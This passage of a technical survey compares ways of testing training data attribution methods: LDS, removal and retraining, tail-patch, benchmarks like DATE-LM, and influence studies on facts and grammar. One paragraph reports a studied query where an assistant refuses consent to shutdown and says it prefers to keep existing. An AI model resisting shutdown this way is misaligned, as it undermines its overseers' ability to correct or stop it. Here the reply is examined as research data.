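*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise. It also distinguishes the LDS on the sampled subsets from the LDS over all possible subsets. The corrections apply to the Pearson correlation, and converting them to rank correlations requires assuming that the predictions and results are jointly normally distributed.

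#### From random halves to single examples

If effects were additive and free of noise, the Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size would equal the correlation between the scores and the true effects of single examples. A method that did well on random halves would then also do well on single examples, at least on average. But redundancy among training examples makes their effects non-additive, so success on random halves does not guarantee success on single examples.

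In the toy data with a second 10, for example, no single removal changes whether the answer exceeds 3.5, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. If each 10 gets a score of 1 and the other numbers get 0, the scores have an LDS of 0.91 on the ten possible pairs, because the answer exceeds 3.5 exactly when the pair contains a 10. These scores are useful for predicting results on small random subsets, but they give the wrong effect for deleting one 10.

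Tests that remove a random half of the training data can also miss an effect that appears only when many more examples are removed. *Concept-TRAK* gives the example of face datasets in which many attributes appear in over half the images. Removing a random half leaves plenty of images with such an attribute, and the model's ability to generate it may change sharply only after far more of them are removed.

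The LDS also tests only sums of scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that different patterns of joint effects can produce the same individual scores. In the earlier Shapley example, each 10 got half the credit whether either one was enough to pass the threshold or the model needed both. A method that predicts the outcome for each subset directly could distinguish these cases, but reducing its predictions to one score per example would remove that advantage.

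#### Which model does the LDS test?

An LDS test compares scores with newly trained models, not with the model whose behaviour someone wants to explain, so a higher LDS does not necessarily mean that the scores explain that model better. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and computed TRAK scores from the model before and after fine-tuning. The scores from before fine-tuning had a slightly higher LDS (0.182, compared with 0.161 after), even though that model had not yet trained on any of the examples being scored.

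They also computed scores for an image classifier using substitute networks. A network of the same design as the classifier gave an LDS of 0.32, and a version with a quarter of the parameters gave 0.28. A larger network of a somewhat different design gave only 0.10. The LDS therefore seems to test whether scores capture what a type of model tends to learn from the data. Such a test is useful for choosing training data, but it can't confirm an explanation of one model's answer.

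### Removing the top-ranked examples

A more direct test removes the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model and measures the change in its behaviour. A large change shows that the removed group mattered, but not that every example in it did, or that no other group of the same size would have mattered more. The test needs only a few retrained models per group, but researchers can't reuse them to test another method, because each method selects different examples.

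Removing any large group of training data may change a model, so the test needs a comparison with random removal. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on text that included biosecurity material. They scored each token for its effect on the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

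The comparison should also account for the random seed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Steven Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts that a model had answered correctly. When they retrained the model on the same data with new seeds, it answered 86% of them correctly on average. A test that used the original model's 100% as its baseline would therefore show an average drop of 14 percentage points even if no training examples had been removed.

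The total number of examples removed should also be the same for each method. A common procedure removes the top 500 examples for every query, but the lists for different queries overlap more under some methods than others, so the totals differ. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, this procedure would have removed 4,800 documents for one method and 18,200 for another, so they fixed the total instead.

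### Counting removals until a prediction flips

Another test counts how many top-ranked examples researchers have to remove before the retrained model changes its prediction. Fewer removals indicate a better ranking for that query. Ilyas and colleagues used this test and found that a fifth of their classifier's predictions could each be flipped by removing fewer than 40 training images. A successful flip shows that the prediction depended on the removed group and gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest group whose removal would flip it.

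A high count is harder to interpret, because it can result from either redundant data or a poor ranking. If the toy data contained a hundred 10s alongside the 1, 2 and 3, even a perfect ranking would require removing all hundred before the answer fell below 3.5. A low count is ambiguous for queries on which the model was nearly undecided, because a new seed alone might flip the prediction. Researchers should therefore compare methods on the same queries and check how often the prediction flips when no examples are removed.

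The test takes a lot of computation because researchers have to retrain the model for several group sizes per query. They can test fewer sizes by starting with a large group and then narrowing the range, but this assumes that removing more examples always makes a flip more likely. That assumption can fail when the effects of different examples cancel each other out.

### One more training step

In the tail-patch test, researchers train the finished model for one more step on a text that the method retrieved, and measure how much more probable the target answer becomes. This requires so little computation that they can use it on models far too large to retrain. A good result shows that further training on the text would make this particular model more likely to give the answer.

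This test doesn't show that the text contributed to the model's existing behaviour. In the toy model, an extra training step of size 0.01 on the 10 raises the answer from 4 to 4.12. The same step on a 12, which was never in the training data, raises it to 4.16, so the 12 would count as the better source under this test.

The test can also miss texts that the model has learned well, because another training step on them changes almost nothing, even if the model would never have learned the answer without them. It favours attribution methods based on gradient similarity, which estimate the effect of this kind of step. The test is best suited to questions about further training, such as which documents would strengthen an answer if the model saw them again.

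### Finding wrong labels

Researchers can test a method without retraining by planting wrong labels in the data and checking whether the method ranks those examples near the top. They often rank examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example. Zhu and Cangelosi also used it to find images that were already mislabelled in MNIST. A good result supports using the method to clean data, but *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* cautions that such tests measure only part of a method's quality.

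Zhang and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels in a dataset of 1,000 examples and computed attribution scores from untrained networks with random parameters. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all ranked the wrong labels higher than chance. Those labels could not have influenced untrained networks, so the scores must have reflected something else, perhaps that the labels clashed with those of similar images. Such scores are enough for finding labelling errors, but success at finding them is weak evidence that a method can explain what a trained model learned.

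### DATE-LM and the simple baselines

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on three practical tasks for language models: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. The gradient methods included gradient similarity, LESS, EK-FAC and DataInf, another approximation of influence functions. The baselines included BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations.

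#### Choosing training data

In one experiment, Jiao and colleagues used each method to select web text, trained a billion-parameter model on the selection for 200 steps, and averaged the model's scores on seven benchmarks. When training started from the later of two checkpoints, random selection scored 49.8, BM25 and gradient similarity both scored 50.3, and a classifier that rates the educational value of text scored 50.6. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much. The differences in score are small, and 200 steps may be too few to show the benefit of choosing data to suit the model.

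They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three target benchmarks. Gradient similarity and LESS both scored below the average of three random selections on every benchmark. A weighted form of representation similarity did best on two of the benchmarks. On one benchmark, the random selections differed by 1.5 points, so some of the gaps between methods may be noise.

#### Finding unsafe examples

For the second task, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless chats. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses, such as refusals, to toxic requests. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every unsafe example above every harmless one. The attribution scores come from Llama 3.1-8B.

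| Method | Harmless chats only | Safe responses included |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |

The attribution methods often misidentified the safe responses as unsafe, while the classifier was barely affected. This is a good reason to use the classifier for filtering unsafe text. But the classifier doesn't use the trained model at all, so its success also shows that the task mostly tests recognition of unsafe content. A refusal may strongly affect how a model handles toxic requests. A method that ranks the refusal highly could therefore measure the strength of its influence correctly and still lose points, although it should give the refusal the opposite sign from an unsafe response.

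#### Tracing facts

Earlier benchmarks for tracing facts favoured BM25 because the relevant texts shared names and other words with the queries. Jiao and colleagues reduced this advantage by swapping names in the training texts, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned consistent but false facts. They then measured recall, the share of relevant texts that each method placed in its top 50.

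| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.226 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.493 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.491 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines here, but their results support this only for Pythia-1B. On the larger model, representation similarity nearly tied with the best gradient method, and the gradient dot product did worse than BM25. No method was best on all three tasks. The results depended on how the researchers built each task as well as on the methods, and the tasks differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

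### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, released in October 2026, to change one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts. In the main task, each of 50 made-up functions always returned one fixed made-up symbol. The names of the functions and symbols were new to the model's vocabulary, so it could learn the pairs only from the fine-tuning documents.

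Yu and colleagues wrote the queries in a format that appeared in none of the documents about the facts. For a fact with N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02. TRAK normally compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and the table also includes a version that keeps about 127,000.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | TRAK, less compression | EK-FAC | BM25 |
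|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Most of the other gradient methods never scored above 0.35. BM25 scored perfectly because the function's name appeared in both the query and the relevant documents. The gradient methods missed this obvious link even though the model had learned the facts.

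Factors other than redundancy may have contributed to the decline. TRAK's recall fell much less when compression was reduced, so some of the decline came from discarding information. Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model was trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50. This difference in repetition could explain part of the decline.

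They report that, for most methods, the number of facts mattered much less than the number of documents per fact. But EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when they increased the number of facts from 50 to 100, with ten documents each.

A second task trained the model on rules, such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it had a red strap and to another if it didn't. The queries used new nouns and new combinations of properties. No gradient method had recall above 0.32, while BM25 again had perfect recall because the documents and queries used the same words for the properties.

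#### Distractors

In another version of the main task, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every document. Each distractor was a single line in the same format as the query, giving the same output for a different function. EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06 and TRAK's from 0.36 to almost zero. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because the distractors did not contain the name of the function in the query.

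The methods may have confused similar wording with influence, but document length also affected the results. A distractor had about 12 tokens, while a document about a fact had around 250. Most gradient methods average the loss over a document's tokens, so a relevant token counts for much more in a short text.

#### How relevant tokens get diluted

A document's gradient is the sum or average of contributions from its tokens, and only a few tokens may carry the fact. The other tokens can obscure their signal, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution. Using the loss makes dilution worse because its gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This factor gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, which after training often include the ones that state the fact.

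Suppose a document has 240 tokens. The token that states the answer has a log-odds score of 20, and the model predicts it with 99% confidence. The other 239 tokens have random scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts each with 50% confidence. Summing the scores gives:

| Gradient used | Contribution of the answer token | Typical size of the noise from the others |
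|---|---|---|
| Loss | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 0.5 × √239 ≈ 7.7 |
| Log-odds | 20 | √239 ≈ 15.5 |

The answer token is practically invisible when we use the loss, but stands out somewhat from the noise when we use log-odds. If we average only the ten highest token scores, the document with the answer token scores about 4.0, and a document of pure noise scores about 2.1. These averages otherwise vary little between documents, so the relevant document is easy to find.

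Yu and colleagues tested both changes. The table shows the recall of the gradient dot product for one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Gradient used | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Combining the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods on which both could be fully tested. The gains varied by task and method. On the rules task, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55, but no other method exceeded 0.35. TrackStar's average recall was still only 0.13 with distractors present.

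Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them also removed much of the distractors' advantage. With distractors present, EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.18 to 0.99, and the gradient dot product's rose from 0.05 to 0.85. So once the gradients preserved the relevant signal, most of the remaining failure came from dividing by document length, not from the similar wording.

Users must also choose the number of top tokens. Ten worked well for the function task, but more sometimes worked better for the rules. Users can't check this choice directly on ordinary training data, because nobody knows which documents are relevant.

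### Does stating the fact mean changing the answer?

The benchmark treats the documents that state a fact as responsible for the model's answer. This is reasonable for each group of documents as a whole because the facts are invented, so without any document that pairs a function with its symbol, the model could answer correctly only by chance. But if 50 documents state the same fact, removing one of them may change nothing. High recall therefore shows that a method found the group, but it doesn't show that any one document in the group was necessary.

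The distractors seem to have changed the models' answers, even though they did not state the facts. With ten documents per fact, models trained without distractors answered every query correctly, while those trained with them averaged 78%, although this varied widely between seeds. A method that gave distractors large scores might therefore be detecting a real effect, but it would be wrong to count them as helpful if they made the right answer less likely. Settling this would require removing distractors and retraining, which Yu and colleagues did not report doing.

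They ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing dataset of about 1.6 million training examples with labels showing which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The labels marked 11,522 examples as stating these facts. For each attribution method, they removed the same number of examples, as selected by that method, then retrained the model and compared its accuracy with that of models trained on all the data. EK-FAC and the gradient dot product used log-odds and the top ten tokens, while TRAK used only log-odds.

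| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, points | Fall on other facts of the same kinds, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Chosen by gradient dot product | 18% | 23 | 7.7 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

The three gradient methods rank in the same order under both definitions of ground truth, but BM25 ranks first by recall and last by the effect of removing the examples it retrieves. BM25 found most of the examples that stated the facts, but removing them had a modest effect. EK-FAC found far fewer, yet removing the examples it retrieved lowered accuracy five times as much as removing every labelled example. A benchmark that measured only recall would have ranked BM25 far ahead of EK-FAC.

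Removing the labelled examples may have done so little for several reasons. Other sentences may state the same facts without a label, or the model may infer the answers from related text. The model may also have partly known some answers from its original training, even though it got them wrong before fine-tuning. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark uses invented facts, which rules out earlier knowledge and makes it a cleaner test of retrieval. But a method that does well on it may still miss the other ways a model learns ordinary facts.

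A larger fall in accuracy isn't always a better result either, because an attribution method could score well on a removal test by finding only documents that teach the general form of an answer. Removing the documents EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds by about 14 points, probably because some of those documents taught that general form. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell about three times as much, so the selection was partly specific to them. Comparing the effects on related and unrelated facts is the way to detect whether a method has found only general documents.

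## Whether influential text is relevant to a language model's output

In Yu and colleagues' removal test, the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest strongly affected a model's answers, although most of them did not state the relevant facts, according to the dataset's labels. Rankings for language models are often mixed in this way. Some of the top texts plainly concern the output, others share only a word or a theme with it, and a few have no visible connection. Researchers have nevertheless used such lists as evidence that, for example, a model has learned a general method or is imitating a character. Whether the lists support these conclusions depends on why the unexpected texts rank so high.

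### From shared words to shared themes

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used influence functions with EK-FAC to estimate which pretraining passages most raised the probability of a response. They studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work with influence functions had about 300 million.

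In one query, an assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, each of the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query. One was a news report about a governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew cannot stay, and the next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The models differed similarly on a word problem about selling clips. The smaller model's passage came from a lawsuit over the clips that held an elevator, while the larger model's worked through an average step by step.

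Grosse and colleagues picked some of these illustrations by hand. For the clips problem, they skipped five of the smaller model's passages that only repeated stray words and showed the larger model's second-ranked passage instead of its first. A reader who knows the query can also find a common theme in many passages, especially a theme as broad as survival.

A test with translated queries depends less on such judgements. The researchers took the ten English passages with the most influence on the shutdown reply, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same passages' influence again. The influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. A second query gave the same result. Shared words are an unlikely explanation, because the translations have almost no words in common with the passages.

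The scores were still sensitive to word order. A passage had much influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. For the prompt "The capital of Poland is", the sentence "Poland's capital is Warsaw" could therefore score highly while "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" scored almost nothing, even though a reader would call both relevant. Either the model learns little from the second sentence, or the estimate fails to capture what it learns. Training a model on one order and testing it on the other could show which explanation is right.

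Influence was also spread over many passages. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), reports that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, but that the influence of any one passage is much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. This is evidence against word-for-word recitation. The ten highest-ranked passages may therefore account for only a small part of the response.

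Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-playing replies result from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The top passages fit that account, but the assistant was a fine-tuned model, and the researchers computed influence only for the pretrained models, so no fine-tuning example could appear in the ranking, however much it had contributed. They also searched only part of the pretraining data and checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than against retraining.

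### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

Facts allow a stricter test of relevance, because one can check whether a text states or implies them. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a given fact. They also built FTRACE-TREX, the dataset that Yu and colleagues later used. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and chose facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, every method ranked a small set of candidates that included all the sentences labelled as stating it.

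The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct text. It is 1 if the first correct text is always ranked first and 0.5 if it is always ranked second. BM25, which does not use the model, scored 0.78. Similarity between the model's internal representations scored 0.64, TracIn scored 0.62, and a combination of the two scored 0.68.

TracIn scored 0.62 with checkpoints from before fine-tuning but 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, which is odd because the method should find what the model learned at that stage. One possible cause is saturation, where the model has already partly learned a fact in pretraining, so the fine-tuning gradients contain little information about it. The labels also miss text that supports a fact indirectly. For example, a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was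 born in Honolulu. On invented facts, which rule out both problems, TracIn beat BM25.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended fact tracing to a full pretraining run in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and scored all 365 million passages for 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, scales every gradient to the same length. They also ran it on 19.6 million labelled Wikipedia sentences.

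TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 when it searched for the right sentence among about 300 distractors to 0.001 when it searched all the Wikipedia sentences.

Chang and colleagues judged each method by whether its top texts stated the fact and by how much those texts raised the answer's probability in the tail-patch test.

| Texts chosen by | Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | Reciprocal rank, web text | Rise in probability, web text |
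|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that change the prediction. The texts TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer more than even the sentences labelled as correct did. These results show that stating a fact and strengthening an answer are different properties, but they do not show which texts the model originally learned the fact from, because the tail-patch test favours gradient methods and can miss texts that the model has already learned well.

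Many of TrackStar's top texts were related to the answer without stating the fact. About 62% of them named the answer at least in part. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from an association between names and countries. For a question about a person's native language, the top passage said that the person was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Other texts look like noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit.

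The texts also helped in checking answers marked as wrong. Of 1,592 such answers, 28.5% had a supporting passage among the top ten, and many of those answers were right. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the benchmark expected "comedian".

The texts TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more data. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on texts that state the facts. A better model might also have gradients that are easier to compare, which would improve the ranking even if the sources of its knowledge stayed the same.

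### Documents that demonstrate a method

Relevance is harder to define for reasoning problems, since a document can help without containing the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated the influence of documents totalling 2.5 billion pretraining tokens on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared answers to factual questions with those to three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

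Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. In the mathematical tasks, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a solution with formulae or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models solve such problems by combining procedures from documents that contain similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving the answers.

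The similarity between problems is the strongest part of this evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the documents. If the models had memorised each answer, a document would mostly help with the one problem it contained. But the similarity could come from a shared procedure, shared notation, or a general effect on mathematical text. The content of the top documents suggests a shared procedure, though this judgement was made after seeing the ranking.

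Finding no answer in the top documents would be weak evidence that the model never used one. The 2.5 billion tokens are a sample, so a document with the answer could be outside it. The method can also miss answers within the sample. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Removing documents that demonstrate a procedure and retraining the model would test the conclusion directly. Lee and colleagues did this on a small scale with the worked examples in their arithmetic data.

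### Removing a property and looking for it in the ranking

Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier studies never isolated the property that the influential texts were supposed to have. Their own experiment has three steps:

1. Divide the training data into sentences that have a chosen property and sentences that do not.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without the sentences that have the property. Keep the queries that only the full model answers correctly.
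3. Score the training sentences for those queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts. The models were versions of GPT-2, and the largest training set for the grammar tests had 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, and a model was right if it gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for the largest training set. The tests used 100 pairs for words that need a negation and 1,000 pairs for each of the other phenomena.

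| Phenomenon | Acceptable and unacceptable sentence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Pairs lost | Pairs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
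| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |

The model trained on the filtered text fell to about chance or below on three of the phenomena. It still did well on quantifiers after "there", perhaps because the filter missed some of the relevant sentences. In a manual check of 100 sentences, the filter caught 78%.

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by subtracting each one's influence on the unacceptable sentence from its influence on the acceptable one. They did this for the pairs that the filtered model had lost. The next table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

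| Phenomenon | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every phenomenon, but its results ranged from 30% to 86%. BM25, which searches for matching words, was perfect for reflexive pronouns, about as good as K-FAC for word order in questions, and worse than K-FAC for the other two phenomena. BM25 finds reflexive pronouns easily because the pronoun appears in the query, yet most of K-FAC's top sentences did not contain a reflexive pronoun.

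The relevant sentences that K-FAC did find often repeated the word in the query. For reflexive pronouns, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query. Words that need a negation showed the most variety. For these, 17% of the relevant sentences contained a different word of the same kind, such as a sentence with "anymore" that supports a query with "at all".

The subtraction also requires a suitable unacceptable sentence. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, ranking by influence on the acceptable sentence alone recovered much less of the removed text. Someone auditing a model usually starts with a single output, so it would help to write an alternative that differs only in the feature of interest.

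#### Why facts were harder to recover

For facts, the best result was 35% with the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% with the model trained on Wikipedia. Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% named just one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

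Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on the practice of scaling every gradient to the same length. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one mention of Buenos Aires contributes 1 in the direction that matters for the query, and every other token contributes 1 in an unrelated direction of its own. The normalised score is then the relevant part divided by the length of the whole gradient:

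fragment with one mention and 4 other tokens: 1 / √(1² + 4) = 0.45

article with three mentions and 300 other tokens: 3 / √(3² + 300) = 0.17

The fragment ranks above the article, although the article contributes three times as much in the relevant direction. But without the scaling, long, irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large.

The low figures for facts also depend on how successes were counted. To suppress a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity was rare enough. But in the ranking, they counted a sentence as a success only if it named both. Some of the sentences counted as wrong were therefore among those whose removal had made the model lose the fact.

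The choice of queries is also a problem. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but it gained 158 that the full model did not know. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a competing answer, so that with Warsaw removed, the model may name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, which can change answers by itself. If the filtered model gained 158 facts for reasons other than lost evidence, it may have lost many of the 261 for such reasons too. For those facts, no attribution method could be expected to rank the removed sentences at the top.

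The grammatical results fit this explanation. The filtered model gained only one pair for each of the two phenomena that K-FAC recovered best, and 103 for reflexive pronouns, which K-FAC recovered worst. Four phenomena are too few to show whether the explanation is right. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would help, because researchers could then keep only the queries that the filtered models lose with every seed.

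The comparison with BM25 on facts is also not quite fair. With a pair like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting one score from the other cancels the contribution of "Paris", so BM25 can match only on the answer. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using the correct statement alone.

These results come from models with at most 355 million parameters and a single seed for each size of training set. The scores cover a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the full data. The experiment is a better test of relevance than earlier ones, but its percentages may not hold for larger models.

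### A flawed estimate or indirect evidence

When a top-ranked text has no obvious connection to the output, the estimate may be wrong, or the model may have learned from the text in a way a reader would not expect. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) favours the first explanation, having found that influence functions did poorly in most of its tests on language models. The paper attributes this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

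Poor results on a test of relevance cannot decide between the explanations, because both predict them. The experiments in the table can.

| Experiment | Result if the estimate is wrong | Result if the text is indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the unexpected texts and retrain | No more damage than removing similar random texts | More damage |
| Correct a known error in the estimate | The texts drop out of the top ranks | The texts remain |
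| Compare queries the model has and has not learned | The texts rank equally high for both | The texts rank higher for what it has learned |

Chang and colleagues' tests of TrackStar's components show the effect of correcting the estimate. On the Wikipedia sentences, scaling the gradients to equal length raised a simple gradient method's mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266 and its tail-patch result from +0.35% to +0.65%. The texts that dropped out were therefore less relevant and had less effect on the model than the texts that replaced them, as one would expect of noise. Noise may also explain some of the strange texts that remain in TrackStar's rankings.

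Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC almost always retrieved more of the removed text for queries the full model had learned from that text than for queries it had not, but the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and word order in questions. In those cases the scores may mostly reflect resemblance between texts, much as attribution scores from untrained networks could find wrong labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

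#### Removing only the unexpected texts

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the removal experiment. They trained five language models, each with 67 million parameters, on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models differed only in their initial parameters. They then used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how much each supported the models' choices on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that a filter identified as containing it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data.

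One query pair tested whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". The influential sentences without this structure included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Its reflexive pronoun refers to the subject, but there is no clause between them to make the choice difficult.

They removed the 60,000 sentences and retrained each model with the same initial parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all five models and for all 15 phenomena. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used for the ranking.

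Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for a different phenomenon lowered it by 0.3 points. Removing sentences that BM25 selected for sharing words with the queries had less effect than removing the influential ones. These results are hard to explain if the unexpected sentences had been selected by mistake.

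For the five phenomena with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon also did less damage than removing influential sentences that didn't. This doesn't show that direct examples matter less in general, because Dai and colleagues chose them at random but chose the indirect ones for having the most influence. A fairer comparison would remove the most influential sentences of each kind.

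The influential sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the phenomenon. Each filter consists of several conditions, such as a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject. For the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. They were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the queries in vocabulary.

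This is good evidence that influence functions can find texts that affect a model's output even when those texts lack the property in question. Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages should be read with this in mind, because a sentence that counts as a failure in their test may still have helped the model. They found that most such sentences were partly connected to the phenomenon, but they did not retrain the model without them.

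Dai and colleagues' experiment also has limits. They did not check by hand how many direct examples had slipped through the filters. The result applies to the 60,000 sentences as a group, not to any particular sentence near the top of a list. The largest losses tended to occur where the models had barely learned the phenomenon. On one kind of question, they were right only 31% of the time even with all the data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases, removing the sentences may have changed the models' preferences for certain sentence patterns in the test rather than their grasp of grammar.

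#### From an effect to an explanation

A confirmed effect can still have several explanations. The sentence about ESPN's personalities could teach a model that a reflexive pronoun agrees with its subject, or it could make "themselves" more likely after any plural noun. Removing the sentence would have a similar effect in both cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could remove sentences with the same structure but other pronouns, or test the model on sentences where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular.

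Some explanations are easy to check without retraining. If the 8-billion-parameter model guessed Addis Ababa from the name Alemayehu, as its top-ranked passage suggests, it should often give the same answer for an invented person with that first name.

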